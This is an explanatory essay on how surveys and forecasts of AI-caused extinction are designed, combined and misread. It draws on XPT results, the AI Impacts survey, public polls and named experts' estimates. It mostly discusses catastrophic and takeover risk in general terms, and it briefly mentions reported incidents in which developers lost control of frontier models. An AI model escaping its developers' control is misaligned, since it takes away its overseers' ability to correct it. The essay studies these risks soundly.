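| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the combination would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in AI makes all four results more likely, so they are closer to a single surprise, and the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than 65 to 1.

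Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't always a mistake. Someone who spreads their forecast evenly over ten possible test scores will give 10% to whichever one comes up. Over 38 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should be surprised about twice by something they gave a 5% chance. The AI results are still worrying because the errors on all four questions were in the same direction.

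Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts. Both groups did far better than its sample of the public, which scored at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

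Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Assuming no change earns a good score on such questions, but it would give no warning of a first catastrophe.

The missed AI forecasts have limited bearing on extinction estimates. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by multiplying the chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 by the chance that it then kills everyone. If they had put the chance of arrival at 50%, learning that it is certain would raise their estimate to 0.76%. If they had put it at 90%, as the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration did, their estimate would rise only to 0.42%. Both figures are well below the AI specialists' 3%.

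To get from 0.38% to 3%, the superforecaster would also have to think that powerful AI is more dangerous than they had assumed. Faster progress could be a reason to think so, because it leaves less time to make AI safe, but a score on a mathematics test isn't enough to establish that the danger is greater. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

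The misses are better evidence about how much to trust very small probabilities. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years, on a subject with plenty of data. A respondent who gives AI-caused extinction a 1 in a million chance is claiming far more certainty about a harder question. None of the resolved AI results received a probability near that low, so we can't tell from the record whether anyone can make such forecasts well.

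More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine; otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.

### Scoring people against each other

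When the outcome won't be known in time to score forecasts against it, reciprocal scoring is a possible substitute. Karger and colleagues propose randomly splitting accurate forecasters into two teams and having each team predict the other's median answer. If the other team's members are careful and want to get the right answer, a forecaster's best prediction of that team's median is the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth.

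How well the method works depends on whose views people are predicting. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random stranger's view on a complicated subject might answer 50%, because they would expect the stranger to say that. Teams could also agree on a number in advance, or all make the same lazy guess, and still score well, so the organisers need rules that make such strategies impractical. In the XPT, participants gave their own estimates of long-run risks without any reward for accuracy, and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

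Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams share. Two teams of superforecasters predicting each other's answers about the Mathematical Olympiad would probably have settled near 2.3% and received excellent scores. A shared answer format causes the same problem. If both teams were like the public sample and used a percentage box, each would score well by predicting 2% for AI-caused extinction. With the 1-in-X format and its list of rare events, each would score well by predicting 1 in 30 million, so both formats would pass the test despite producing very different estimates.

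Karger and colleagues accept that measures like reciprocal scoring are second best, and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce random variation or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. Reciprocal scoring can encourage effort on a long-range question, but the designer still has to choose the question's format by testing it on known hazards.

### An experiment on time and format

A designer can use a single experiment to test how deliberation time and answer format affect extinction estimates. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to one of four groups. Half the respondents answer when ready, and the other half must wait at least five minutes before answering, without receiving new information. Within each half, some type a percentage, and the others choose an order of magnitude from buttons and then narrow it down.

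Each person answers the question about AI-caused extinction first and then estimates the probability of about eight known risks, from catching a cold to winning a lottery. If the known risks came first, they could act as reference events. If the designer wants to include reference events, all four groups should see the same ones.

The analyst converts each answer to a base-10 logarithm, so that 1% becomes −2 and 1 in 10,000 becomes −4, and compares the averages of the groups. Answers of zero have no logarithm, so the designer needs a rule for them before collecting any data. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

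| | Percentage box | Order-of-magnitude buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when ready | −2.0 (1%) | −4.5 (1 in 32,000) |
| Wait at least five minutes | −2.2 (0.6%) | −5.1 (1 in 126,000) |

People who answer when ready give answers 2.5 units lower with the buttons than with the box, and people who wait give answers 2.9 units lower. The average difference is 2.7 units, or a factor of about 500. Waiting lowers the answers by 0.2 units with the box and by 0.6 with the buttons, an average of 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. In this example, format affects the answers far more than time does, and waiting may have a larger effect with the buttons than with the box.

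The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16 × (spread / difference)² people, where the spread is the standard deviation of the answers. With a spread of two orders of magnitude, a more cautious assumption than the earlier 1.5, detecting a difference of half an order of magnitude takes 16 × (2 / 0.5)², or 256 people per group and 1,024 across all four groups.

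The average effects of time and format are easier to detect because everyone contributes to both comparisons. With 1,024 people, the experiment could detect an average effect of 0.35 units, so it would probably detect the 0.4-unit effect of waiting. It could detect a difference in the effect of waiting between the two formats only if that difference were about 0.7 units, and in the example it is 0.4. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 2,000 people.

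Answers about the known hazards show whether the lower estimates are more accurate. If people who use the buttons overstate the risk of death by lightning by a factor of 3, people who use the box overstate it by a factor of 1,000, and both groups are about right on colds, that would be a good reason to prefer the buttons for small probabilities. But if the buttons also cut the estimated chance of catching a cold from 60% to 5%, they lower estimates for common and rare events alike, and there is no reason to put extra trust in the lower figure for extinction. The same check applies to the five-minute wait.

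A pilot with about 50 people is enough to estimate roughly how widely answers vary. If the spread is three orders of magnitude instead of two, each group needs 576 people.

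## Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Governments and newspapers usually quote one figure from a survey, such as the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. Analysts can combine the individual answers in several ways, and for tiny risks the choice of method can change that figure by a factor of 200 or more.

Suppose five people estimate the same risk as 0, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1% and 10%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result.

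| Summary | All five answers | Without the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Median | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0 | 0.058% (about 1 in 1,700) |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer. The 10% answer contributes 2 of the 2.2 percentage points, and changing it to 50% would raise the mean to 10.2%. Changing the 1 in a million answer to 1 in a trillion would lower the mean by only 0.00002 percentage points. Neither change would affect the median.

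The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, because one zero makes the product zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from language models, sets the combined forecast to 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1, and it does this for every method it tests, including the mean. That makes sense if a forecaster who answers 0 has proof that the event is impossible, but few people who answer 0 in a survey have such proof.

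### What to do with zeros

Unless the questionnaire asked people what they meant by 0%, the analyst can't tell "impossible" from "too small to write out", and has to drop the zeros or replace them.

Dropping them removes the people who thought the risk was lowest. In the example, it multiplies the median by 50, because the middle of the remaining four answers lies halfway between 1 in 10,000 and 1%. Replacing zeros with a small number keeps those people in, but the result depends on the number:

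| Value used for the zero | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | about 1 in 390,000 |

The choice of replacement value for zeros matters more when zeros make up a larger share of the answers. In the XPT, 7 of 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were exactly zero. Replacing them with 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in 10 million would lower the geometric mean of odds by a factor of only about 2. If 30% of a public sample answered 0, the same change would lower it by a factor of about 250.

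### Rounded answers

Most answers to percentage questions are round numbers. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) documented this in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the work to answers from 2002 to 2014. When the survey asked for the chance of an economic depression within ten years, 23% of answers were 50, another 15% were 0 or 100, and about 1% were not multiples of five.

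About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. That is mildly encouraging for surveys of rare events, but the "ends" were all answers below 25% or above 75%, and the smallest answer above zero was 1%.

Giustinelli and colleagues suggest reading each answer as a range, which the analyst infers from the person's other answers. Someone who answers 5%, 85%, 30% and 60% seems to round to the nearest 5 near the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle. Their 5% could then mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. If they answer 0% to a question about extinction, they may believe anything up to 2.5%, a range that includes both 1 in a million and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

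If the five people in the example had used a slider with whole percentages, their answers would have been 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10. The mean would still be 2.2%, but the median would be 0. If the two people who believed in a tiny risk didn't want to call it impossible, they would have chosen 1%, and the median would be 1%. A median of 1% may therefore show only the smallest number people like to enter. The XPT's public sample gave a median of 1% for extinction through nuclear war by 2030, and also 1% by 2050. Taken literally, those figures would mean there is no risk between 2030 and 2050.

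Answers of 50% are harder to interpret. Some may mean "I don't know", but Kleinjans and van Soest, in *Rounding, Focal Point Answers and Nonresponse to Subjective Probability Questions* (2014), found that rounding could explain almost all the 50% answers to three of the four questions they studied. An analyst would exclude these answers if they were read as "I don't know", but keep them as rough estimates if they were read as rounded. In a survey of 100 people, a single 50% adds half a percentage point to the mean, which is more than the superforecasters' median, so it is worth calculating the mean both with and without these answers.

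### Careless answers

Careless answers inflate the mean estimate of a tiny risk, just as a few answers of 50% do. If everyone believes the risk is 1 in a million, but 5% of respondents click at random on a scale from 0 to 100, the mean is about 2.5% and the median stays at 1 in a million. The geometric mean of odds rises to about 1 in 500,000 if none of the random answers is exactly 0 or 100.

The median is this stable only because the other 95% of respondents agree. If their beliefs vary with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the careless 5% raise the median by about a third. With the same spread, a careless 30% would raise it about thirteenfold.

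Both shares are realistic for online panels, where most of the estimates collected in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) run from 4% to 30%. Litman and colleagues repeated a 2020 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to check its finding that 4% of Americans said they had drunk or gargled household cleaner to prevent COVID-19. They surveyed 1,288 people and added questions such as whether respondents ate concrete for its iron content. Every report of drinking cleaner came from inattentive or otherwise unreliable respondents.

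According to Pew Research Center, some members of opt-in survey panels rush through as many surveys as they can because each one earns a small reward. The XPT's public sample also came from a website that pays participants. In that sample, people who forecast near-term events more accurately tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Careless answers could produce that pattern, but so could a real difference in judgment.

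A questionnaire should include two or three questions with only one plausible answer, and the designer should decide before collecting data which wrong answers will exclude a respondent. Excluding people because their extinction estimate looks too high would build the analyst's opinion into the result.

### The spread behind 0.38%

The XPT superforecasters' highest answer on AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. About half of the answers are so close to zero that they look the same on an ordinary percentage chart, even though they differ by many orders of magnitude. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk below 1 in 5 million.

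Half of the superforecasters answered below the median of 0.38%, but the median does not depend on how far below. It would be the same if the 40 lowest answers had all been 0.1%, or all 1 in a trillion. Saying that superforecasters "think the risk is 0.38%" is misleading, because 0.38% is only the middle of a wide range of views. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. Their answers about extinction by 2030 were more scattered, covering about ten orders of magnitude.

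Converting all 156 forecasts above zero, from experts and superforecasters together, into a constant risk per year gives:

| Summary | Annual risk of AI-caused extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 9.6 million |
| Median | 0.013% | 1 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 440,000 |

The mean forecast is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. But the forecast at the 95th percentile is about 489,000 times the one at the 5th, so the result depends even more on whom the organisers invite than on how they combine the answers.

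### The case for each summary

For a cost-benefit calculation, the mean is usually the right starting point. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. If each of the five people in the example is equally likely to be right, the chance of the catastrophe is 2.2%. With eight billion people alive, that is about 176 million expected deaths, compared with 800,000 at the median. The median can also hide a serious risk. If 60 people say 0 and 40 say 10%, the median is 0 and the mean is 4%.

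Arithmetic means of probabilities also add up to 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example with three experts and three such events. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. The same flaw would make the combined figures inconsistent in a survey that asks about several causes of extinction.

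A commenter on the essay objects with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replies with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine give a tiny figure because the sequence is long, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know whether the high answer comes from knowledge or from a mistake. The two sides in the XPT disagree about which of these explains the high estimates of AI risk.

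An analyst who thinks some people are more likely to be right than others can weight the answers unequally. If the analyst gives the person who said 10% a 1 in 100 chance of being right and splits the rest equally among the other four, the weighted mean is 0.35% instead of 2.2%. Stating the weights lets readers challenge them.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who have seen the same evidence and differ mainly in how they turn it into a number. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exact when all the reports repeat the same evidence. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, it also had a lower average logarithmic penalty (0.370) than the median (0.380) or the mean (0.392), where lower is better. But those forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, so the comparison offers no evidence about risks of 1 in a million.

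Some forecasters also multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1, which is called extremizing. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments, and show that it exactly corrects the error when everyone understates their log-odds by the same factor. Scale compression is an error of this kind. If people's answers kept only 0.6 of their log-odds, dividing by 0.6 would correct them, turning the example's 1 in 1,700 into about 1 in 250,000. Nobody can measure this factor for extinction, so an extremized estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's guess.

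All of these methods except extremizing give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right estimate can lie outside that range. According to the essay, if two experts both started at 50% and independent evidence moved each to 25%, the combined estimate should be 10%. If independent evidence instead moved both from 10% to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%. Surveys rarely ask what people believed before they saw the evidence, so analysts usually can't make this calculation.

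The median is the best summary of what a typical respondent said, and a few zeros or careless answers barely change it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on questions that have resolved. The median is the obvious choice for a newspaper reporting public opinion, but it doesn't show how high the answers above it went, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

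### What to publish

A survey report should show the whole distribution on a logarithmic scale, or at least the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, with the number of respondents. It should also give the shares of 0% and 50% answers next to the chart. If the report gives a mean, it should state how much of the mean comes from the highest few answers, and what the mean would be without respondents who failed the attention checks. Publishing the anonymous individual answers, as the XPT's organisers did, lets readers try other ways of combining them.

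Results from different answer formats should be kept separate. In the XPT's public sample, the medians from the two formats were about six orders of magnitude apart. Pooling all the answers into a single geometric mean of odds would produce an apparent compromise that depends on how many people answered in each format and that neither set of answers supports.

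## Reading published surveys of AI risk

In early January 2024, journalists reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a real survey, but the question also covered futures in which people survive without any power, and it specified no time frame. Respondents reached it at the end of a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

Readers can find most of this in a survey's questionnaire or methods section. They should check seven things:

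1. What exactly would happen, and by when?
2. What did respondents have to assume, for example that somebody builds superhuman AI or that governments do nothing?
3. Did they type a number, move a slider, tick a range or choose a phrase, and could they answer below 1%?
4. Which examples, arguments or other people's estimates did they see first?
5. How long did they spend on this question, as opposed to the whole survey?
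6. Who answered, and what share of the people invited?
7. Is the published figure a median, a mean or the share of people above some threshold?

### Expert forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years under each of two scenarios. In the first, AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the second, progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

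| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could quote either 0.08% or 10% as the experts' view, although one is 125 times the other and neither is an estimate of extinction. The 10% is conditional on rapid progress and covers a milder event, so a reader has to adjust for both before comparing it with an extinction estimate. If a reader gives rapid progress a 25% chance (an invented figure) and treats every other future as slow, the overall risk of the milder event is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. The XPT's AI specialists put extinction at about a quarter of their figure for the deaths of 10% of humanity. If that ratio holds for this panel too, the 4% becomes an extinction risk of about 1%.

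The median of 0.08% shows that forecasters could give estimates well below 1% in this format. They also explained their reasoning in writing, so they probably spent longer than people who only enter an answer. The Institute's summary does not report the time spent per question.

A second set of figures from 2026 are for a much smaller disaster. Experts in a study announced by the University of Queensland (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million people is about one eight-thousandth of humanity. Assuming modest countermeasures, the experts put only 5 of the risks above 10%.

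The experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and spread their answer evenly over the levels would give catastrophe 20%, so a figure just above 10% isn't necessarily a sign of alarm. The 18 figures also can't all be independent estimates of separate disasters, because the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be over 85%.

Some surveys do not report a probability. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. That group would include both a respondent with a threshold of 1% and an estimate of 2% and one with a threshold of 50% and an estimate of 60%. The survey also closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models,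 and its lead author noted that many respondents had since revised their predictions. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% could share that preference.

### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

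The 5% in the headlines came from an AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those with working email addresses.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. For another question, respondents had to assume that there will be machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

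| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

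The question about losing control covers one way AI could cause the outcome, which can't be more probable than AI causing it in any way. Yet the median estimate for losing control was twice as high. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as support theory predicts.

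Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5%. Either respondents expect almost all of the risk to fall within a century, or many of them would answer 5% for any period.

Respondents typed their own numbers, so they could have entered 0.001%. When cleaning the data, Grace and colleagues changed entries such as "<20" to 20, which slightly raises the results. The medians also don't show how widely researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

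The same survey shows that AI researchers' forecasts depend on the question format even on a subject they know well. Half the respondents gave the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. AI Impacts had found a gap in the same direction in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

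A change of wording made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for four specific jobs and named one that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that working through examples may have shifted their expectations. If so, a few minutes of structured thought moved experts' forecasts by decades. But the questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the one about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.

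Grace's *FAQ* (2025) gives the survey's length as about 15 minutes. The questions about specific AI tasks alone required 12 numbers from each respondent, so few can have spent more than a minute or two on extinction.

### The critics and the replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

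The answers give little sign that this assumption raised the numbers. The question that included it had the lowest mean, 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the others. The format may explain the difference, since respondents might start from 20% when dividing 100% among five outcomes and from 50% when asked whether something will happen. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. This criticism is harder to answer, because nobody can do one in two minutes.

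Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the survey and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. One of the three wordings did name a mechanism, loss of control, and it produced the highest estimates. More detail would make the event clearer but might also raise the estimates.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, mostly defends its sample in the FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many people away. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction.

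Some bias remains, since Dietterich, for example, thought the survey too alarmist and refused to take it. Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions. They would make up about 8.5% of the researchers the survey reached. If they had all answered 0%, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which according to Grace is still 5%.

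This calculation assumes that the remaining non-respondents think like the people who answered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers such emails from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers and people who want a voice are more likely to reply.

Whom a survey invites can matter more than who replies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes one group of forecasters as junior AI professionals who hold many views common among people who work on AI safety. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence above 10%, while 38% of the AI authors put it at 10% or more.

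*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression, using an open question with no list of dangers to choose from. When AI researchers were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% lost jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the focus on extinction misrepresents the field, and criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future.

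The two results are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question measures priorities, so the 3% is not an estimate of risk. The question's categories also overlap, since another 4% of researchers named alignment and control.

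The two teams give different response rates for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues only because they count differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace reports 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed out of about 99,500 invitations. The 15% for the AI Impacts survey counts everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare it with about 7.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues published their results in 2026, but the answers date from the summer of 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 AI Impacts survey were still to come.

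### Whether the 5% would survive another format

The XPT's public sample lowered its estimates by almost six orders of magnitude when the format changed, and AI researchers might do the same to some degree. Grace gives several reasons to doubt it. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave far higher answers, such as 50%, which would be an odd way to express a tiny probability. Grace also knows of no other result like the XPT's.

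The XPT's public sample also gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, but the median changed in the other format, which weakens the argument about whole numbers. Some high answers may not be probability estimates, since respondents can use 50% to mean "don't know".

Grace and colleagues also argue that people who have thought more about AI risk give higher numbers, so examples of rare events probably wouldn't lower their answers much. Two tables in their paper conflict on this point. In one, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. The other gives a median answer of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The extinction questions show a smaller difference, with medians of 9% for people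 who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less.

That difference is still evidence against the idea that longer thought sharply lowers the estimates. However, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think about a danger because they already fear it. People can also think about AI for years without comparing its risks with the odds of being struck by lightning or winning a lottery.

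The effect of a change of format depends on whether the answers are summarized by their median or their mean. If everyone who answered 5% or less to the general question really meant 1 in a million, the median would fall to 1 in a million. But the mean would only fall from 16.2% to about 13%, because at least 41% of respondents gave 10% or more. The median, which is the headline figure, is therefore fragile even if all the high answers are sincere, while a cost-benefit analysis based on the mean would barely change. To lower the mean substantially, a new format would have to lower the estimates of the most worried researchers, whose views are probably the most settled.

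Kauk put the general question about extinction to 241 language models, which can answer the same question with different amounts of reasoning. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The maximum amount of reasoning raised the odds by 7% compared with a medium amount, which would take an estimate of 10% to about 10.6%. This difference is small enough to be chance. But more reasoning widened the models' ranges of uncertainty, mostly by raising the upper end.

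The models' answers are weak evidence about people. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may largely be repeating published figures, including the AI Impacts results. For the same reason, readers should not treat the models' agreement as 241 independent opinions.

### Polls of the general public

Polls that ask people to choose a phrase rather than a number produce some of the most alarming headlines. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The question as reported gives no time frame, and "somewhat likely" could mean a 10% chance to one person and 60% to another. Respondents can also tick a phrase in a few seconds without estimating a probability.

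A 2023 Rethink Priorities poll asked Americans for numerical estimates of AI risk. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A newspaper could accurately report that more Americans chose 1% than any other number, or that half of them saw a risk of at least 15%. Neither fact alone describes the full set of answers, and the usual doubts about answers of 1% and 50% also apply.

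Comparing the two polls gives a rough idea of what the phrases mean. If both reached people with the same views, the 53% who chose "somewhat" or "very" likely would be those with the highest numerical estimates. The lowest of those estimates would be slightly below 15%, so "somewhat likely" would start at about a one-in-seven chance. However, two years of AI news between the polls may have changed people's views.

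The public is more pessimistic than forecasters about some AI risks and less pessimistic about others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, participants estimated the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In the XPT, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

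Scale compression would produce this pattern. The public's estimates rose by 1.4 units of log-odds between the rare event and the likely one, while the superforecasters' rose by 2.8. The comparison uses different groups of people, surveyed four years apart, so it can't prove that compression is the cause. But it is a reason to be wary of treating a high public estimate of extinction as a sign of unusual fear.

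### Numbers from named people

Single estimates from prominent people spread widely, often without the question that prompted them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported a departing colleague's warning in a post on X. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%.

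Hubinger's estimate has a clear event and date, which makes it more informative than most. But "above 10%" covers both 11% and 60%. The word "could" is also ambiguous, because an AI system might be able to kill everyone and never do it. He chose the format himself and may have picked a round number below his actual estimate. He works on the subject full time, so he has presumably thought about it for far longer than a survey respondent. Readers still can't tell whether the figure came from a calculation or an overall impression.

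The period also matters when comparing the estimate with others. At a constant rate, a 10% risk per decade compounds to about 54% by 2100. Hubinger may instead expect most of the danger in the next few years, so his figure for the century could be only slightly higher than his figure for the decade. His ten-year estimate is at least twice the median AI author's estimate with no deadline.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates from the same period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the exact wording of two older estimates, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

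| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | Ten years | None quoted |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None quoted | None quoted |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None quoted | None quoted |
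| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None quoted | None quoted |

Williams's 70% figure, which reached the public through a news report, is the easiest to misquote because it assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance and put the risk at 10% in that case (both numbers are invented), his overall estimate would be 40%. Amodei and Bengio didn't mention extinction in their estimates, and a civilisation-scale disaster could leave billions of people alive.

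Lists of such numbers usually omit these details. One in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a difference in odds of a factor of about ten million. A note with the list cautions that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe. Differing definitions may therefore explain some of the gap, but they could hardly explain all of it.

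People can view similar risk estimates in opposite ways. Lina Khan offered about 15% as an optimistic figure when a podcast host pressed her for one. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes a risk of at least 10% that AI leads to human extinction as "ridiculously high". Khan had only moments to answer, and she may have meant a broader set of bad outcomes than extinction. She may have used 15% to mean "probably fine", while Nanda was judging 10% against what is at stake.

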